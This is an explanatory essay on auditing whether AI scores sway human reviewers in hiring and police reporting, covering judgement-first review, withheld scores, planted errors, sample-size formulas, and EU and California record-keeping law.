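The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a photo, video or document. The history can record which camera or program produced the file and what edits followed. The software calculates a digest, a short code that changes if the file changes. It then signs the digest with a secret key, so anyone can check that the file still matches the signed history.

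A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a series of events. Each entry contains a digest of the one before it. If someone changes "file opened at 10:02" to "file opened at 9:58", that entry no longer matches the digest in the next one. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate the later digests or delete the last few entries, so someone outside the company should regularly receive a copy of the latest digest.

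Neither method guarantees that the original entry is true. A camera can correctly sign a photo of a screen that displays an AI-generated image. If a company's software writes "recruiter reviewed the file" whenever someone clicks "confirm", the signed statement may be false. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about their own signed records, adding that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact. A signature also doesn't prevent someone from deleting the record.

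Missing records are easier to handle if the company decides in advance what to do about them. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a change to a program doesn't go into use if its record is missing or fails the check. They don't report how the design performs in practice. A company could likewise hold the rejection email until the recruiter's record exists. This would discourage deletion, but it would also give recruiters a reason to fill in fields just to get emails sent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends letting a professional suspend the process when evidence is missing instead of forcing them to complete the record.

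Signatures can therefore strengthen a claim of presence or activity that the company recorded correctly. They add no evidence of influence.

### Recording a judgement before the score appears

The company can find out what the recruiter would have decided by asking before showing them the score. The recruiter reads the application and records "interview" or "reject". The software locks this answer, then displays the score and lets the recruiter make a final decision. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a document evaluation tool with a similar process. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, and the tool then displays the two side by side.

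This is the only design here that can reveal an individual change of mind:

| First judgement | System's recommendation | Final decision | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Reject | Reject | The recruiter switched to the system's view after seeing it |
| Interview | Reject | Interview | The recruiter's view prevailed over the system's |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | Both reached the same result separately |
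| Reject | Reject | Interview | The recruiter changed their mind for some other reason |

In the earlier example with 1,000 files, this record would show which 100 the recruiter deferred to the system on, which 20 the recruiter overruled it on, and which 880 they agreed on from the start. If the first judgements are genuine, it would also distinguish a recruiter who agrees independently from one who merely confirms the system's judgement.

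A recruiter who reverses a decision after seeing a score may have done so because of something they noticed on a second look. To allow for this, the software could sometimes ask for a second look without revealing the score. If recruiters reverse themselves on 3% of those files and on 13% of files where they see the score, the score probably accounts for about 10 of the 13 percentage points. That figure is an average, so it can't show which individual reversals the score caused.

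Recruiters could defeat the design by entering "interview" every time and considering the application properly only after the score appears. They could also see the score on a colleague's screen or paste the application into another AI system. The company can detect the first trick by checking whether the initial judgements vary with the applications, but the other two are harder to detect.

### Hiding scores, planting errors and reviewing twice

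Another option is to **withhold scores at random**. The software scores every application but hides half of the scores from the recruiter. In the example with 1,000 files, the recruiter agreed with the system on 98% of files when the score was visible, and would have agreed on 88% without it. The difference of 10 percentage points estimates how often the score changed the decision. This is an average, and it can't show whether the score changed the decision on a particular candidate, because each decision is made either with the score or without it.

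Comparing rejection rates instead could hide the effect completely. If the scores turned 50 interviews into rejections and 50 rejections into interviews, the number of rejections would stay the same. Comparing how often decisions agree with the system would show both kinds of change, although people who deliberately go against a score would offset some of the effect.

Recruiters can see when a score is missing, so they may take extra care with those files, and the comparison would then partly measure the effect of that care. Withholding scores all year, instead of during a one-week audit, would give recruiters less reason to treat those files as a test.

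A company can also **plant known errors** and count how many the recruiter catches. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) argues that organisations should routinely test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice. Suppose the company gives 40 clearly qualified candidates a score of 20 instead of their real score of 80, and the recruiter overturns 30 of the resulting recommendations. The recruiter caught 75% of the errors, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The company would have to correct the other 10 before any of those candidates received a rejection.

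Planted errors can show that a recruiter who almost never overrides the system is paying attention. They test whether the recruiter would have changed the result if the recommendation had been wrong, which is what many candidates want to know. But the answer is again an average, and it applies only to similar errors, since a recruiter who spots an absurdly low score might miss one that is slightly too low.

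Draft One's version of this test is probably too easy. An agency can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must remove before submitting the report. An officer could find such a sentence by skimming and still miss that the draft names the wrong suspect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, also reported in July 2025 that a bug had let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards at least three times.

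Realistic errors are harder to spot, but recruiters may still learn what they look like or warn each other. Recruiters could also catch the errors by rejecting almost every recommendation, so the company has to count how many correct ones they reject. The position of the errors may matter too. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports, tested the effect of early impressions by varying whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. A company should therefore spread its planted errors throughout the recommendations.

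The last option is a **blind second review**, in which another recruiter decides without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, because rubber-stamping would occur there. If the second recruiter finds strong candidates among the rejections the first recruiter confirmed, the first may not have been checking properly.

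A blind second review can't show what the first recruiter would have decided without the score, because people have different standards. If the second recruiter agrees with the system on 88% of a random sample and the first agrees on 98%, the gap could come from the score or from one recruiter being stricter. Swapping their roles on other files would help separate the two explanations. The second recruiter must also receive both rejections and interviews, because someone who receives only rejections knows what the first recruiter decided.

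### How many files a company needs

Suppose a company uses the judgement-first design and expects recruiters to change about 10% of their judgements after seeing the score. It wants an estimate that is within 2 percentage points of the true rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of files it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected rate, E is the margin of error and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. This gives

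n = 3.8416 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864.4

so the company needs 865 files. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 3,458. A small employer with only 100 files would have a margin of about 6 points, so an observed rate of 10% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 4% to 16%.

Random withholding needs more files because the company has to compare two groups, each with its own uncertainty. If recruiters agree with 98% of visible recommendations and 88% of hidden ones, estimating the difference to within 2 points takes about 1,203 files in each group:

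n = 3.8416 × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 1,202.4

Both calculations assume that the company selects files at random and that one decision doesn't affect the next. A sample taken only on Monday mornings could miss a recruiter who stops reading files in the afternoon. The result also applies only to the recruiters, the system and the kind of job in the sample. If the supplier updates the system, the company may have to take a new sample.

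### What the law requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must record who checked the results. A recruitment system could therefore have a detailed log of its scores that doesn't name the recruiter.

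According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. If a supplier runs the scoring system, the employer may control very little of the log. Six months may also be too short if a candidate is slow to complain.

The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending regulation extending the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 12 will now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

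California has a more specific law for police reports. *Penal Code section 13663*, enacted through SB 524, requires agencies to label reports that officers write with AI and to have the officer sign that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must record who used the AI and which footage the AI processed.

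Comparing the first draft with the final report can reveal changes that the signature alone would not. If a man "raised his hand" in the draft but "threatened me" in the final report, the threat was added after that draft, and a defence lawyer could ask the officer about it.

A comparison of the two texts can still credit the wrong party. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can dictate or type notes for it to include. According to Axon's guide, the log records whether the officer provided notes but not their content, so a fact the officer supplied can look like the AI's contribution. If an officer asks for a longer version and the agency has kept only the first, the AI's new sentences may look like the officer's.

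Keeping more drafts would reduce this problem. The March 2025 version of California's SB 524, as the state legislature summarised it, would have required agencies to keep every draft created before the final report. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists amendments that limited some requirements to first drafts and narrowed the audit trail.

The law responds to a dispute over how Draft One originally worked. EFF found that the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, leaving no record of who had written what. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the tool to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report,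 unlike one typed by a single author, combines text from two sources.

EFF has the better argument if the aim is to find out what the officer contributed. The AI's draft shows which words the officer started with, whereas earlier drafts written by the officer show how they changed their mind. Keeping the AI's draft also appears to have been technically possible. Axon (2025) describes a programme that used a language model to compare Draft One's text with the final reports and assess the changes, though police agencies could leave the programme.

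Axon now lets US agencies keep the original draft, but the setting is off by default and the software doesn't save the edited versions in between. An agency in California would have to turn the setting on or keep the first draft some other way.

### Objections to keeping these records

Detailed logs can be used to spy on staff. A record of every keystroke and pause could reveal a recruiter's health problems or private messages, and managers may use it to punish slow workers. In the EU, an employer that used a high-risk AI system to monitor its recruiters would have to tell them and their representatives first, but giving notice wouldn't make the monitoring proportionate.

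The designs that measure influence need much less intrusive data. A first judgement, a recommendation and a final decision are enough to detect a change of mind, without a camera or a keystroke log. Planting errors involves some deception, but the company can tell recruiters that it does this without revealing which files contain the errors. It can also report results for the team instead of for each person.

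Cost is a weaker objection to recording first judgements. A company that claims to review every file should already be paying for the reading time, which is about 58 hours for 865 files at four minutes each. Recording the first judgement might add 30 seconds per file, or about seven hours in total. A blind second review is much more expensive because someone has to read every file again, so most companies would probably use it only for a small sample.

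Recruiters may also change their behavior to look diligent in the log. If managers reward long review times, people will leave files open without reading them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that "a fully populated checklist can conceal poor review" and recommends evaluating the quality of the record as well as its completeness. Planted errors make diligence harder to fake, because a recruiter has to read the files to catch realistic errors without rejecting good recommendations.

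The most difficult objection is that judging first can change the decision. A recruiter who has already written "interview" may stick to it out of pride, or may think more carefully and become less open to the score. The company would then be measuring how the score influences recruiters who judge first, which could be quite different from how it influences recruiters who see it immediately. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, judging first did not protect participants from bad advice, which shows that the effect can be hard to predict.

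One solution is to use the judgement-first process for every candidate, so that the company measures the process it uses. If the company wants to use that process only for an audit, it can randomly assign files to the two processes and compare the final decisions. Suppose recruiters' final decisions agree with the system on 98% of files when they see the score first and on 93% when they judge first. The audit has then changed about 5% of decisions, and the company shouldn't apply its results to the ordinary process without disclosing that difference.

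### Rewriting the candidate's email

The company's original email said that "an automated system was used and a human reviewed the decision". With an ordinary access log, it could instead write:

> Our system scored your application 41 out of 100 and recommended rejecting it. A recruiter who could see this score had your application open for four minutes and then confirmed the recommendation.

This is a clear improvement, but the candidate still can't tell whether the score influenced the recruiter. If the company adopts the judgement-first process, it can write:

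> Our system scored your application 41 out of 100 and recommended rejecting it, as it does for every score below 50. Before the score appeared, a recruiter had your application open for four minutes and recorded the decision "reject". Their stated reason was that your application showed four months of retail experience and the job requires twelve. The recruiter then saw the score and kept their decision. In a random sample of 865 applications this year, recruiters changed their first decision after seeing the score about 10% of the time.

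Each part of this email has a record behind it, and a specific finding could prove it wrong:

| Part of the email | Supporting record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The score, recommendation and threshold | The scoring log and the dated settings | A different score or threshold in force that day |
| "Before the score appeared" | The times of the first judgement and the score's display | An earlier display of the score to that recruiter |
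| Open for four minutes | The access log | No opening, or a different length of time |
| The first decision and its reason | The locked entry | A different entry, or a later change to it |
| Kept the decision | The final result | A change after the score appeared |
| About 10% of cases | The sample's records and the method of selection | A recount, or evidence that the sample wasn't random |

The email doesn't state that the recruiter read the application carefully, because no record proves that. It gives the recruiter's stated reason without claiming that it caused the decision, and the candidate can still dispute that reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules, uses a similar example to show why specific reasons matter. Someone who learns that the company counted four months of experience can check that number, which they couldn't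 do if told only that "we considered your employment information." Contestability also asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered.

Ordinary software can fill in the email from these records once the recruiter has finished, so the company doesn't need to ask the AI system what the recruiter did or how much it mattered.

For a candidate whom the recruiter first wanted to interview, the middle of the email would instead read: "Before the score appeared, a recruiter recorded the decision 'interview'. After seeing the score, the recruiter changed it to 'reject'." Most companies would be reluctant to send this, and it might well lead to a complaint. The original email would have been the same for both candidates.
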